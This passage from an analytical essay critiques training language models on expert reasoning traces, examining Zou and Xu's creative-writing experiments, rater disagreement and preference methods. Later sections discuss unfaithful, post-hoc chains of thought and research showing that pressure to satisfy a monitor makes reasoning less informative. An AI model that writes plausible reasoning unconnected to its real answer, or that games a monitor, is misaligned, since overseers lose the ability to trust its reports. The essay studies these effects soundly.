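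Zou and Xu also claim that a choice that satisfies every constraint must be surprising. If four independent constraints each rule out 80% of the options, only $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, survive. But a small set of options can still include the most obvious one. When the phone rings, a character will probably answer it, and that may be what the story needs. Their own scheme has a category, "formulaic", for writing that is calibrated but predictable. They reply that such writing satisfies only some of the constraints, but this makes the claim hard to test, because they could say that any predictable choice that works has missed one.

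### Testing the formula on published fiction

The formula depends on a reader's probabilities. Zou and Xu imagine an ideal reader and approximate it with Qwen1.5-7B, a pretrained model. They took 20 passages of Chinese and English fiction, and a colleague with over 20 years of professional writing experience rewrote each one in blander language. In a Stephen King passage, a character's "bolt of fright" became feeling "a little bit tired". Zou and Xu then measured how much the preceding text helped the model predict each version. The average gain was 0.689 bits per token for the originals and 0.320 for the rewrites, and the original had the higher gain in all 20 pairs.

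The result is consistent, but quality may not explain it. The originals have the same author as the text before them, so they share its vocabulary and rhythm, while the rewrites come from someone else. A good rewrite by another novelist might also have scored lower, but Zou and Xu didn't include one.

The measurement can also give bad writing an excellent score. Suppose a novelist mistakenly pastes in a paragraph from the previous chapter. The paragraph is as improbable as any other without the context, but a language model given the context can predict nearly every word, because models are good at continuing a repetition. The mistake would fail the theoretical test, because no author intends it and no reader expects it, but the experiment replaces those constraints with the preceding text.

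In six of the 20 pairs, the blander rewrite was easier for the model to predict in context than the original. Zou and Xu treat low uncertainty in context as the mark of calibrated writing, so by that measure alone these six rewrites were better. The King passage is one of the six, although the paper's commentary says its rewrite became harder to predict. Zou and Xu acknowledge that a model's probabilities are an imperfect proxy and may mislead where an apt expression is rare or the model's training text is biased.

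### The case against rubrics

Zou and Xu developed the formula because they distrust the usual ways of scoring writing. A rubric gives separate marks for features such as plot, character and style, and combines them in a weighted sum:

$$S=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

In a story, the value of one feature depends on the others. A long silence can be powerful if a character is hiding something and dull if they aren't, so no fixed score for silences is right. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a sum of separate scores has no term for the combination.

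Zou and Xu began their own project with a very detailed rubric of six main categories, each with two or three subdivisions, some of which they divided again. Annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole, but couldn't say which category was at fault, and when they had to choose one, their scores distorted the judgement. Zou and Xu report this as a failure but give no figures. They add that a rubric can't reward qualities its designers didn't foresee. They also object to preference votes, which they say pull a model towards average taste, when the best writing often appeals to few people at first.

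The objection to weighted sums is sound, but a rubric can use different categories for different stories. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses about 19,000 pairs of writing prompts and matching criteria for reinforcement learning. In a separate test, other models revised their writing using either model-generated or human-curated criteria, and an automated critic scored the results. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.855 with criteria generated by Kimi-K2 and 0.824 with the human-curated ones. This doesn't compare rubrics with expert traces, but it suggests that developers can drop a fixed list of categories and still use rubrics.

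Zou and Xu plan to use 56 yes-or-no checks to score stories in later work. They defend this by arguing that rubrics are acceptable for measuring finished writing but not for training a model to write. That distinction is hard to maintain, because developers can use any automatic score as a reward.

### Ninety-four traces and forty questions

The SNAKE-100 dataset contains 105 traces that Zou and Xu produced with the BC Protocol. They held back 11 to monitor training and trained the model on the other 94. They left bare intuitions, such as a feeling that a sentence doesn't read right, out of the dataset because these contain no reasoning to learn. They think traces are most useful when the expert makes a judgement, notices a constraint, and changes their mind.

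Zou and Xu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had been pretrained but not trained for chat. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. Twelve epochs, or passes through the data, took less than six minutes on one GPU.

The main test had 20 literary questions and 20 factual ones. Each literary question offered a good and a bad option for the same point in a story. For each option, the score is the improvement in its log-probability when the model has the context:

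$$I(x;y)=\log P(x\mid y)-\log P(x)$$

The gap between the two options shows how strongly the context favours the good one. The main metric, which Zou and Xu write as $\Delta(\Delta I)$, is the change in this gap after training:

$$\Delta(\Delta I)=\big(I_{\text{good}}-I_{\text{bad}}\big)_{\text{trained}}-\big(I_{\text{good}}-I_{\text{bad}}\big)_{\text{untrained}}$$

By epoch 5, the average literary gap had grown from 14.37 to 23.94. In the table, $d$ is the average change divided by its standard deviation, and the $p$-values are from one-sided tests for improvement.

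| Epoch | Literary change | $d$ | $p$ | Factual change | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.54 | 0.22 | 0.273 | −1.37 | 0.727 |
| 3 | +4.12 | 0.30 | 0.226 | −2.34 | 0.676 |
| 4 | +7.87 | 0.47 | 0.049 | −1.64 | 0.551 |
| 5 | +9.58 | 0.50 | 0.041 | −3.04 | 0.689 |
| 6 | +8.41 | 0.38 | 0.095 | −0.97 | 0.580 |
| 8 | +9.57 | 0.38 | 0.077 | −3.04 | 0.676 |
| 12 | +11.71 | 0.39 | 0.062 | −1.15 | 0.536 |

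Zou and Xu take epoch 5 as their main result. They interpret the contrast between the columns as direct evidence that training made the model more sensitive specifically to literary constraints.

### How strong is the literary result?

The literary change is positive and the factual change negative at every epoch tested. That consistency is encouraging, but all seven rows come from one training run and the same 40 questions, so they aren't seven independent confirmations.

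Zou and Xu chose epoch 5 partly because it had the lowest $p$-value. If the seven tests were independent and training had no effect, the chance of at least one $p$-value falling below 0.05 would be about 30%. The tests overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but still above 5%. Even a small correction for this would raise the reported 0.041 above 0.05. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the epoch on one set of questions and reporting the result on another.

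The paper doesn't directly compare the two groups, which it would need to do to support the claim that the effect is specific to literature. One group's result can be significant and the other's non-significant even when the difference between them could be due to chance. As a rough check using the reported effect sizes, the literary and factual changes at epoch 5 differ by 12.62, with a standard error of about 7.1, which gives a two-sided $p$ of around 0.08. The factual result, based on 20 questions, is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +9, so a sizeable improvement is possible there too.

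Even a solid literary gain wouldn't show that the expert was responsible. Zou and Xu didn't train a control model on 94 traces by an amateur or a language model, or on ordinary literary criticism. Any text about why stories work might have moved the scores in the same direction. They also didn't train a model on the same expert's preferences, so the experiment can't support their argument that traces convey more than comparisons do. Because the team built its own test, the model may have moved towards the team's taste without its judgement improving more generally. The training run was so short that repeating it from several random starting points would have taken very little compute.

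### Real literary passages became less likely

Zou and Xu anticipated the worry about using a test they had made themselves, so they also measured the probability the model gave to 20 passages from published literature and 20 from news and popular science, given the text before each passage. All of them came out after June 2024, the cutoff for the model's pretraining data. Zou and Xu explained in advance that if the trained model gave literary passages a higher probability, it would have become more likely to write like them.

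The average log-probability per token fell from −2.890 to −3.703 for the literary passages, a drop of 0.813 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.894). For the factual passages, it fell by 0.670. Zou and Xu specify bits as the unit for this test, so the literary drop means that a typical token kept only about 57% of its earlier probability. This result is much clearer than the one on paired questions, but less welcome.

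It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that training reduced $H(X\mid Y)$. *Calibrated Surprise* estimates that quantity as the average surprise of a passage in context, which rose by more than a quarter on the published literary passages.

Zou and Xu reply that the two tests measure different things. Fine-tuning on a small set of similar texts concentrates the model's probability on that kind of text, so everything else becomes less likely, but the model can still get better at ranking two options. This is possible, as a small example shows:

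| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good option | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Probability of the bad option | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Good option divided by bad | 2 | 6 |
| Probability of any other text | 0.985 | 0.993 |

If the model had to pick one of the two options in proportion to their probabilities, it would now choose the good one 86% of the time, up from 67%. If the probabilities without context stayed the same, the main metric would rise by 1.58 bits. But if the model were writing the story, it would produce the good option six times in a thousand instead of ten. The lost probability has gone to other texts, and the paired questions don't measure whether those are better than either option or much worse.

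The main metric subtracts each option's probability without context, so it can rise even when the probabilities in context don't change. If training makes the good option less likely without context, that option's score goes up. Zou and Xu say that $H(X)$ stays about the same after training, but their results tables don't report it separately.

### Is learning to judge the same as learning to write?

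Zou and Xu never had the fine-tuned model write a story. They say that with such a small model and dataset, the style of the traces would dominate its writing, and readers couldn't tell better judgement from imitation. That is a real difficulty, but other projects have tested their models' writing anyway. For example, RARO's developers had GPT-5 compare their model's poems with published ones.

Zou and Xu also argue that a writing test is unnecessary. A language model consists of a single set of probabilities for the next token. It writes by sampling from them, and we can read its judgement of a text from the probability it gives each token. They reason that improving either ability must improve the other because both use the same probabilities. People can be good critics and poor novelists because appreciation and creation use different mental systems, whereas a language model uses one system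 for both. They think this shared system also explains why about 100 traces are enough.

Judging and writing use the same probabilities, but that doesn't mean a better judge writes better. Ranking two options depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, while writing depends on how the model divides its probability among all possible texts. In the example above, the ratio improves but the model produces the good text less often. Zou and Xu also appeal to the symmetry of mutual information, which means that the constraints provide as much information about the text as the text provides about the constraints. This symmetry has no bearing on whether improving a model's judgement improves its writing.

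If we accept that reading off probabilities is equivalent to writing, the published passages are direct evidence about the model's writing. Their probability fell after training, so the model became less likely to write them. Zou and Xu can't use the equivalence to justify skipping a writing test and then set aside the measurement closest to a writing test.

Zou and Xu take the opposite view in another paper, *QUIET* (2026), which introduces a test in which models fill gaps in a story. They justify the test by saying that a model able to choose the best continuation may not be able to write one as good, just as a skilled critic may not write good fiction. They also warn that the probabilities of individual tokens mostly reflect how common the wording is, which is a problem for a metric built from those probabilities.

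Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same condition, so a good judge should accept both, but a model is much more likely to write the common one. They also find that models often reject their own answers when asked to check them. They needed a dedicated training method, which adjusts for how common an answer is, to bring generating and checking answers into line.

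Training can also change a model's writing without changing its judgement much. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through fine-tuning and preference training. The trained models wrote more predictable stories. Measured by an outside model, their stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the untrained models' stories in one family, and 24% to 25% less in the other. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, though the data can't rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

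There is also evidence that models can judge better than they can write. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them. *UQ* (2025) reports that, on hard questions, models' ability to check answers grows faster than their ability to produce them.

In most of this work, the models judged a text by answering a question about it. Zou and Xu limit their argument to cases where judging and writing use the same form of context, so they could say these results don't apply. But that restriction leaves out what most people would want from a model with literary judgement, such as telling a writer which of two drafts is better.

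### Does more information have to help?

Zou and Xu believe they have a mathematical guarantee that expert traces can't do harm. It rests on a rule of information theory, that conditioning reduces entropy:

$$H(X\mid Y,Z)\le H(X\mid Y)$$

On average, learning an additional fact $Z$ can't increase your uncertainty about $X$. The paper takes $Z$ to be the information in a new trace, and concludes that every informative trace will reduce the model's uncertainty or leave it unchanged.

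The rule holds only on average. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a patient's sore knee is arthritis and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a bleed. After learning that the patient fell last week, the doctor considers the two equally likely, so the uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Averaged across all patients, asking about falls still makes diagnoses more certain.

A larger problem is that the rule describes learning a new fact while the underlying probabilities stay fixed, but fine-tuning changes those probabilities. No theorem guarantees that a few hundred updates to a model's weights will move the probabilities in a useful direction, and in some of the earlier experiments with human-written mathematics, training on correct solutions made a model worse.

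Lower uncertainty isn't always an improvement, because repetitive writing also lowers it. A model that ended every story with the hero waking from a dream would have no uncertainty about its endings.

The guarantee failed in practice on the 11 traces that Zou and Xu held back. As the model trained on the expert's other 94 traces, its loss on these 11 rose throughout, from about 2.73 per token after the first epoch to 4.62 after the twelfth. The probability it gave to a typical token in a held-back trace therefore fell from about 6.5% to 1%.

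This would normally be a sign of overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Zou and Xu respond that the loss measures how well the model reproduces the expert's wording, while they care about how sensitive it is to literary constraints. This is a fair reason not to choose an epoch by the loss alone, especially with only 11 traces. But they can't also claim that more traces will certainly reduce the model's uncertainty.

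### Follow-up and independent evidence

Zou and Xu acknowledge that they tested only one 7-billion-parameter model in one domain, and only on large decisions about plot and character, not on finer matters such as sentence rhythm or the timing of a joke. They also decline to remove one of the three kinds of constraint from the training data to see whether all three matter, because that would divide a holistic judgement into parts, which is their objection to rubrics. This leaves one of their main claims about the data untested.

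The paper leaves some work for a second version, including the release of SNAKE-100, a comparison with leading commercial models, and training runs with 10, 30 and 60 traces. Those training runs matter most for the claim that 100 traces are enough. No second version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and no outside group seems to have tested the fine-tuned model.

The companion benchmark, *QUIET*, doesn't provide the independent evidence that *Creative Quality Alignment* presents it as providing. It tests 12 commercial models on a single Chinese mystery story with 36 gaps, and leaves the fine-tuned model to future work. Its scoring also has problems. The three models that judged whether answers met the story's requirements agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27). Surprise is measured by distance from the other models' answers, and GPT-3.5-turbo, by far the oldest model, ranked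 second of the 12 on this measure.

*COIG-Writer* (2025), a different project, comes closest to a proper writing test. 100 trained university students worked backwards from 1,665 Chinese texts to write the reasoning that might have produced them, and specialists in Chinese literature checked the results. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reasoning and the texts, and four graduate evaluators blindly compared its writing with that of other models. The comparison model had trained on 20,000 general examples, mostly of model-written reasoning.

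The model won only 36% of the comparisons in Chinese when trained on the creative examples alone, but 63% when the team added the 20,000 general examples. The comparison model wasn't trained on the 1,665 creative texts, so the gain may come from the stories as much as from the reasoning. Still, the result suggests that 94 traces alone may not be enough, because even 1,665 creative examples improved the model's writing only when the team added the much larger general set.

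## What does the method assume about the behaviour being taught?

Training on expert traces assumes that experts broadly agree, that they can put their reasons into words, that the written reasons produce the judgement, and that the judgement is good enough to copy. Zou and Xu's model learned from one expert, so its training included no disagreement between experts. Another critic might have judged the same scenes differently and given equally good reasons.

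Preference feedback also needs raters who mostly agree and who know what they are judging. But raters don't have to explain their judgments, so the two assumptions about reasons apply only to traces.

### When experts split 60 to 40

Suppose 100 doctors read the message from the patient on warfarin. Sixty would ask the patient to come in today for a knee exam, and the other 40 would first write back to ask about swelling.

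A model that imitates all 100 replies does best by reproducing the split. If it gives the first reply a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q=0.6$, where it equals 0.67. A model that gave the majority's reply a probability of 0.98 would have a loss of 1.58, because it would leave a probability of only 0.02 for the minority's reply. If the developers sample from the trained model in the usual way, six in ten identical patients will get an appointment and four will get a question. With full traces, the model's output will also include a confident argument for whichever reply it starts on.

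Now suppose the doctors compare the two replies, and 60% prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the policy that does best on the RLHF objective when a share $p$ of raters prefers a reply $y$:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

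They say the penalty strength $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises each side's share to the tenth power. The table applies the formula to the doctors.

| Starting probability of the majority's reply | $\beta$ | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 50% | 0.01 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 86.5% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 36.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.5% |

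These are the values that training aims for, and a real run may not reach them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that with no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring reply. The last two rows show an exception to the pull towards the majority. If the starting model hardly ever writes the majority's reply, the penalty can preserve that bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

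Neither method identifies which doctors are right, and the 40 might include every specialist in clotting disorders. Which method does less harm depends on why the doctors disagree. If some of them were careless, favouring the majority removes many of their mistakes, while imitation keeps them. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. If the doctors have good reasons on both sides, favouring the majority discards a legitimate view. Slocum and colleagues propose a version of the RLHF objective with a separate weight for diversity, which can keep the split at 60 to 40, but a developer still has to decide whether the split is worth keeping.

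### Three psychiatrists

Experts can disagree even when they are careful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. After practising together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm.

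The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts or self-harm than about replies concerning ADHD. Jafari and colleagues say that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement of any category, although in their own figures disagreement was very slightly higher for replies about hallucinations.

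In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and never ask for help again. The third gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2. In 163 of the 170 cases where the first psychiatrist gave a reply a 4 for boundaries, the third gave it a 2, and the average of 3 represents neither view.

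Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common this is in psychiatry. The measure also counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, a difference that would disappear if each psychiatrist compared pairs of replies. The psychiatrists might therefore have agreed more if they had given preference feedback instead of scores, but the study didn't test this.

The interviews support recording reasons. From the scores alone, a developer would know only that the third psychiatrist was harsh. From the explanation, the developer learns the specific rule behind the scores and can adopt or reject it. But if the developer trains on traces from all three psychiatrists without deciding whether to keep the rule, the model will apply it in some conversations and ignore it in others.

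Training towards single correct answers may also make models worse at recognising when people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict how people would divide over questions such as whether a post was hateful or a chatbot's answer helpful. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it with chat models built on the same base models. When people were closely divided, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the true split in only 18% of comparisons. The distilled models were trained on R1's traces, so imitating traces may pass on this weakness too.

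### Telling the model whose view to take

If experts disagree because they start from different values, a developer can include the values in the question. Researchers call a model that can answer from a requested viewpoint "steerably pluralistic". *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compares several ways of training such a model.

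The researchers' main test used Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs situations, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with moral considerations, such as the right to life. The model had to say whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could go either way. To check whether the model's reasoning matched its answer, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the situation and the reasoning, but not the consideration, and asked it to infer the model's answer.

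| Training of Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | Reasoning matched the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted to reason) | 62.4% | 77.1% |
| Answers alone | 77.1% | no reasoning |
| "Human-written" justifications | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Justifications by GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.9% | 89.6% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 81.1% | 77.3% |

Compared with training on answers alone, adding the "human-written" justifications helped a little, adding those by GPT-4.1 Mini did slightly worse, and using the reward helped most. The order was the same with Qwen2.5-7B.

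These justifications didn't come from domain experts, and GPT-4 probably wrote them. Zhang and colleagues call them human-written, but *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, says that people wrote only the situations. GPT-4 generated the considerations, the justifications and the labels that count as correct. Human annotators checked a tenth of the data, and all three agreed with 87% of the labels. The experiment therefore compares justifications from two OpenAI models, and the accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-4.

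Length may explain the difference between the two sets of justifications. Zhang and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning averages the loss over the whole text. A one-token answer makes up about 3% of the loss after a 30-token justification, but less than 1% after one of 150 tokens. The GPT-4.1 Mini texts were often 100 to 200 tokens long, so training put less weight on getting the answer right.

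The reward raised accuracy but barely changed the match between reasoning and answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward-trained model considers several sides, which makes its conclusion harder to guess. They read 20 of the mismatched traces, and all weighed more than one view. However, one of the paper's examples looks like a plain contradiction. The question was whether respect for autonomy supports diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The model reasoned that the victim hadn't consented, concluded that autonomy "supports the situation, but with some reservations", and then answered that autonomy opposes it. This answer still earns the reward, because "opposes" is the correct label.

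Steering also does not resolve the main disagreement. The model learns what autonomy implies about the trolley problem, but not whether autonomy matters more than saving lives. In their second test, based on US opinion surveys, the researchers treated the most common answer in a demographic group as the correct one. This assumes agreement within the group, so the test still ignores the views of a liberal who disagrees with most liberals.

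### Can experts put their reasons into words?

Zou and Xu deliberately omit bare intuitions from their traces, as well as personal tastes, such as a dislike of second-person narration, and working habits, such as writing the ending first. They compare this to JPEG compression, which discards the visual detail people are least likely to notice.

The comparison is optimistic because engineers can test which details people notice in a photograph, but Zou and Xu haven't measured how much of an expert's judgement rests on a feeling that a sentence sounds wrong. If much of it does, the trace will give too much weight to reasons that are easy to state. Suppose an experienced nurse calls a doctor because a patient looks ill in a way the nurse can't describe, but writes down slightly low blood pressure as the reason. A model trained on the note may learn to call a doctor for every slightly low reading.

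The psychiatrists' ratings suggest that experts may not think in the categories they use to explain themselves. The psychiatrists scored the severity and likelihood of a possible harm separately, but the two scores had a correlation of 0.91. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk. A trace that discussed severity and then likelihood would describe two steps where the psychiatrist may have taken only one. Asking for explicit reasoning can also make a judgement worse when the criteria are hard to put into words, according to earlier research that Ni and colleagues cite.

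When experts can't explain a skill, a model may still learn it from their finished work. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, and three commercial models to write short passages in the style of acclaimed authors. Writers and models both received 20 excerpts from the author they were imitating and a description of that author's style, written with help from literature PhD students. The writers then judged pairs of passages that excluded their own work, without knowing which were human, and preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons.

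The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The same judges now preferred the model's passages 62% of the time. The training data contained passages and summaries of their content, but no explanation of the author's word choices. The result shows that a model can learn a great deal of craft without written reasons. It doesn't show that describing a style is useless, because the fine-tuned models had also seen nearly 600 times as much text, on average, as the prompted ones. The passages were also at most 450 words long, and judging whether a plot works may depend more on reasons that an expert can state.

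### Do the written reasons produce the answer?

An expert can give good reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses "post-hoc reasoning" to mean steps that a model constructs to justify an answer it has already chosen. People do this too, and the doctor's note about the warfarin patient may be partly post-hoc. Such traces can still be useful for training, since even traces with wrong answers improved some models at mathematics. But a model trained on them may learn to choose an answer and to write a plausible argument as two separate skills.

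Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that accuracy and sound reasoning did not always go together. They gave models descriptions of two ideas from AI research and asked which had scored higher on a given benchmark. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea with the two presented in either order, so random guessing would score 25%.

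The traces for the main experiment came from published papers. For each pair of ideas, a language model searched papers that had tested both and extracted any explanation of why one did better, which produced traces for 170 pairs. These explanations give experts' reasons, but the researchers wrote them after seeing the results, whereas the trained model has to predict results that aren't yet known.

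| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Reasoning after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (with reasoning) | 25.3% | not examined |
| Answers alone | 77.1% | none |
| Traces from papers | 37.5% | not examined |
| Traces, then a reward (DAPO) | 71.4% | coherent |
| Traces, then a reward (Dr. GRPO) | 71.4% | short and superficial |
| Reward without traces (DAPO) | 72.7% | absent or repetitive |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. Training mainly rewarded the model for picking the better idea. Without traces, the model stopped reasoning partway through training and gave only its answer. When the researchers penalised responses under 600 characters, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. With traces and Dr. GRPO, the reasoning shrank to remarks such as a claim that one idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates.

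The traces seem to have kept the reasoning readable under DAPO, but they didn't make the predictions more accurate. The two models that started from traces had the same accuracy, although one gave coherent arguments and the other gave poor ones. The second model's predictions can't have depended much on its written arguments, and the first's may not have either. Mule and colleagues judged coherence by reading the outputs and didn't alter the arguments to see whether the predictions changed.

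They also tried traces written by GPT-5, keeping only those that picked the right idea. Training the model to imitate these traces left it at 25.5%, about where it started, and training with the reward then raised it to 68.9%.

Tests on other models give more reasons for doubt. In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models often mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Asking for better explanations doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. When the prompt told it to explain why each step was necessary, its average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the measured necessity of the steps rose only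 from 14.1% to 15.4%. Sentiment is easy to judge without reasoning, so the steps might matter more on harder problems.

Imitation may have an advantage over rewards here. *RFEval* (2026) compares versions of two 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their later training, and finds that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. Its explanation is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reasoning and answer as one coherent text, while a verifiable reward mostly doesn't depend on how the two are connected. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this, since training on either set of justifications produced reasoning that matched the answer better than training with the reward did. But a match doesn't show that the reasoning came first, because a model can write a consistent argument for an answer it has already reached.

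A developer can also directly reward the connection between the reasoning and the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on both images and text became less faithful when rewarded only for accuracy. Giving credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it helped keep the two consistent. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which reasoning is rewarded if it lets a reader predict how the model would answer altered versions of the question.

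### What happens when reasoning is trained to look good

Developers also read a model's reasoning to judge whether they can trust its answer. Training the model to produce reasoning that looks good can make this harder.

Suppose 80% of a medical model's replies are safe. Its reasoning mentions the risk of bleeding in 90% of the safe cases and 30% of the unsafe ones. A reviewer who sees the risk mentioned can be 92% confident that the reply is safe, and one who doesn't see it can be only 36% confident. Now suppose the developers train the model until its reasoning always mentions bleeding, as a good doctor's would, but the replies don't improve. The reviewer can then be only 80% confident in any reply, because the reasoning mentions bleeding whether or not the reply is safe.

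*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already does:

$$I(A;Z\mid X)=H(A\mid X)-H(A\mid X,Z)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning and $A$ the output. If $A$ stands for whether the medical reply is safe, the quantity in the example starts at 0.21 bits and falls to zero. The paper describes models whose reasoning became less informative after training put pressure on it, including pressure to satisfy a monitor that reads it. Training the models to raise this quantity restored much of what a monitor could learn from their reasoning, and also helped models that had not been degraded.

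Expert traces carry the same risk, because imitation makes expert-sounding reasoning more likely whether or not the model's answer warrants it. The risk is probably greater when a grader rewards reasoning that resembles the expert's, since the model can then learn whatever scores well. None of these studies measured the effect with traces written by human experts. In the best case, the reasoning drives the answer, and training on an expert's reasons changes why the model acts as well as how it explains itself. A developer would have to test for that, for example by removing the expert's key consideration from the model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

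### Is the expert good enough?

A model that perfectly imitates an expert who is wrong 20% of the time will be wrong equally often. A model can do better by combining the answers of several experts. If three experts are each wrong 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. But experts with the same training often make the same mistakes, which a majority vote won't remove.

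In some fields, experts perform poorly. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. A model trained on those clinicians' traces could learn to explain its predictions fluently without predicting much better than chance itself.

Copying people holds a model back once it is better than they are. Some models have already done worse at mathematics after imitating correct human solutions. A learned critic has a related problem because it rewards answers that resemble the expert's. A capable critic could mark down a clearly better answer for being different. Preference feedback has the same problem when raters know less than the model.

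Real outcomes can provide a higher standard where they are available. In the research-forecasting study, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on which idea had won reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no training on the task. Training didn't require an expert forecaster, because the experiments had already settled the answers.

For writing, no outcome shows whether an expert's judgement is right, and the choice of expert can change the result. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also asked 131 people without specialist training to judge the passages. These readers consistently preferred the models' writing, even before fine-tuning, when the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. Training on the writers' traces would therefore push a model towards the writers' taste, and training on the public's preferences would push it the other way. When interviewed after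 the study, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own criteria. A trace recorded after the interview might have given different reasons from one recorded before it.

### Which kinds of behaviour fit the assumptions?

The four assumptions hold to different degrees in different kinds of work. The table gives a rough judgement for each.

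| Behaviour | Experts agree | Reasons fit into words | Reasons produce the answer | Expert is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable problems | Usually | Mostly | Often testable | A checker can correct the expert |
| Professional judgement | Varies by question | Partly | Hard to test | Depends on the expert's record |
| Taste | Moderately, among trained readers | Partly | Largely unknown | Only as a guide to one taste |
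| Contested values | No | Often | Often doubtful | Expertise doesn't settle the question |

The method best suits problems whose solutions can be checked, but these are also where expert traces are least necessary. A verifiable reward can replace the expert's judgement on such problems, as long as the model can already find some correct solutions.

The method seems most promising for teaching professional judgement, though a single profession includes different kinds of questions. Doctors broadly agree that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, can explain why, and can check the explanation against what happens to patients. They may disagree about how directive to be with someone who mentions suicide, and they seldom learn what effect a different reply would have had. A developer could collect traces for the first kind of question. For the second, it could ask several experts before deciding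 whether there is a common standard to teach.

Agreement about taste depends on who is judging. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measured it with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Readers with graduate training in writing reached 0.41 on quality and 0.58 on closeness to an author's style, while general readers reached 0.08 and 0.10. Trained readers share enough of a standard for a model to learn something from them, but their traces reflect the taste of a particular group. Zou and Xu's three constraints on creative quality don't remove this problem, because critics can accept all three and still disagree about whether a scene satisfies them.

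The method is least suited to teaching contested values, even though people can often defend those values fluently. Traces can teach a model how someone who puts autonomy first would reason about the trolley problem, but the developers, or whoever they answer to, still have to decide when the model should reason that way.

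## Does expert reasoning work better than preference feedback?

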